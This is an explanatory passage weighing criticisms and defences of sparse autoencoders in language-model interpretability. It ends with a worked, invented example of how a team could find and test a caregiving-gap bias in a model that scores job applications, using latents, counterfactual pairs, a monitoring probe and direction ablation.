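Critics of SAEs can point to their consistent losses to simple methods at detection, steering and removing knowledge from models. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that if SAEs were a major advance, it would not take such a long search to find tasks where SAEs outperform other methods. The few wins the DeepMind team knew of mostly involved simple concepts or contrived settings. In the artificial tests by Korznikov and colleagues, most SAE designs missed most of the known features, which suggests one reason for the losses. The DeepMind team decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority, though Google DeepMind still released *Gemma Scope 2* that December.

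Defenders reply that most of these tests gave the other methods labelled examples of the exact concept being tested, and that supervised methods should win under those conditions. Marks sees more promise in cases where no such examples exist. One is the biased profession data behind the SCR metric, in which no example separates gender from profession. Retraining on the same data cannot remove the bias, but removing the latents for gender might. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words also worked well in his own version of this task, which makes it a weaker demonstration than he had thought. One respondent also asked whether the problem would arise in practice, since a team willing to spend effort on interpretability could often collect better data instead.

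The critics seem right about using current SAEs for detection and steering. The case for using them for discovery is stronger, but the evidence comes mainly from work on datasets, and auditors have not yet shown that SAEs regularly find problems in language models that simpler searches miss. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni's team likewise considers work on better SAEs reasonable, but distinguishes this from believing that current ones are good.

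### From a vague suspicion to a tested probe

Suppose a company uses a language model to score job applications from 0 to 10. Some of the scores look wrong, but nobody knows why. The team has 10,000 past applications with their scores, and a public SAE with 16,384 latents for the model. These figures are invented.

1. **Propose candidates.** The team sets aside half the applications. On the other half, it looks for latents that predict the score after allowing for qualifications and experience. At a significance level of 1%, about 164 latents would pass by chance even if none mattered. Requiring them to pass again on the reserved half leaves about two chance results.
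2. **Name them and widen the list.** The team reads applications on which each latent is strong, weak and inactive. It has a verbaliser describe activations from a few of the strangest cases. It also shows a language model some high- and low-scoring applications and asks how they differ, since this needs no access to activations. One candidate is time away from work to care for a relative.
3. **Test the concept without the latent.** The team writes 400 pairs of applications that are identical except that one explains a career gap by caring and the other by travel. The caring version scores 0.5 points lower on average. If the differences have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 2/√400 = 0.1, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The team has now found a bias, even if it misread the latent.
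4. **Build a probe if a monitor is needed.** The team wants to send affected applications to a human reviewer. It trains a probe on the model's activations, using applications that mention caring leave as positives. The negatives include other career gaps and jobs in care homes, so that the probe cannot succeed by detecting gaps or the word "care".
5. **Validate the probe.** The team tests it on languages and application formats missing from the training data, where the original latent may fail as the one for living rooms did. It compares the probe with the latent, with word counts and with a language model that reads the application. If word counts do as well, the team should use those.
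6. **Check whether the model uses the direction.** The team removes the direction while the model scores the 400 pairs again. If the gap of 0.5 shrinks much more than it does with random directions, the model's scores depend on something in that direction.

If the search in the first two steps had found nothing, the team could not have concluded that the model was fair. The dictionary might have had no latent for the relevant concept, or might have split the concept among many latents, each too weak to pass the test.
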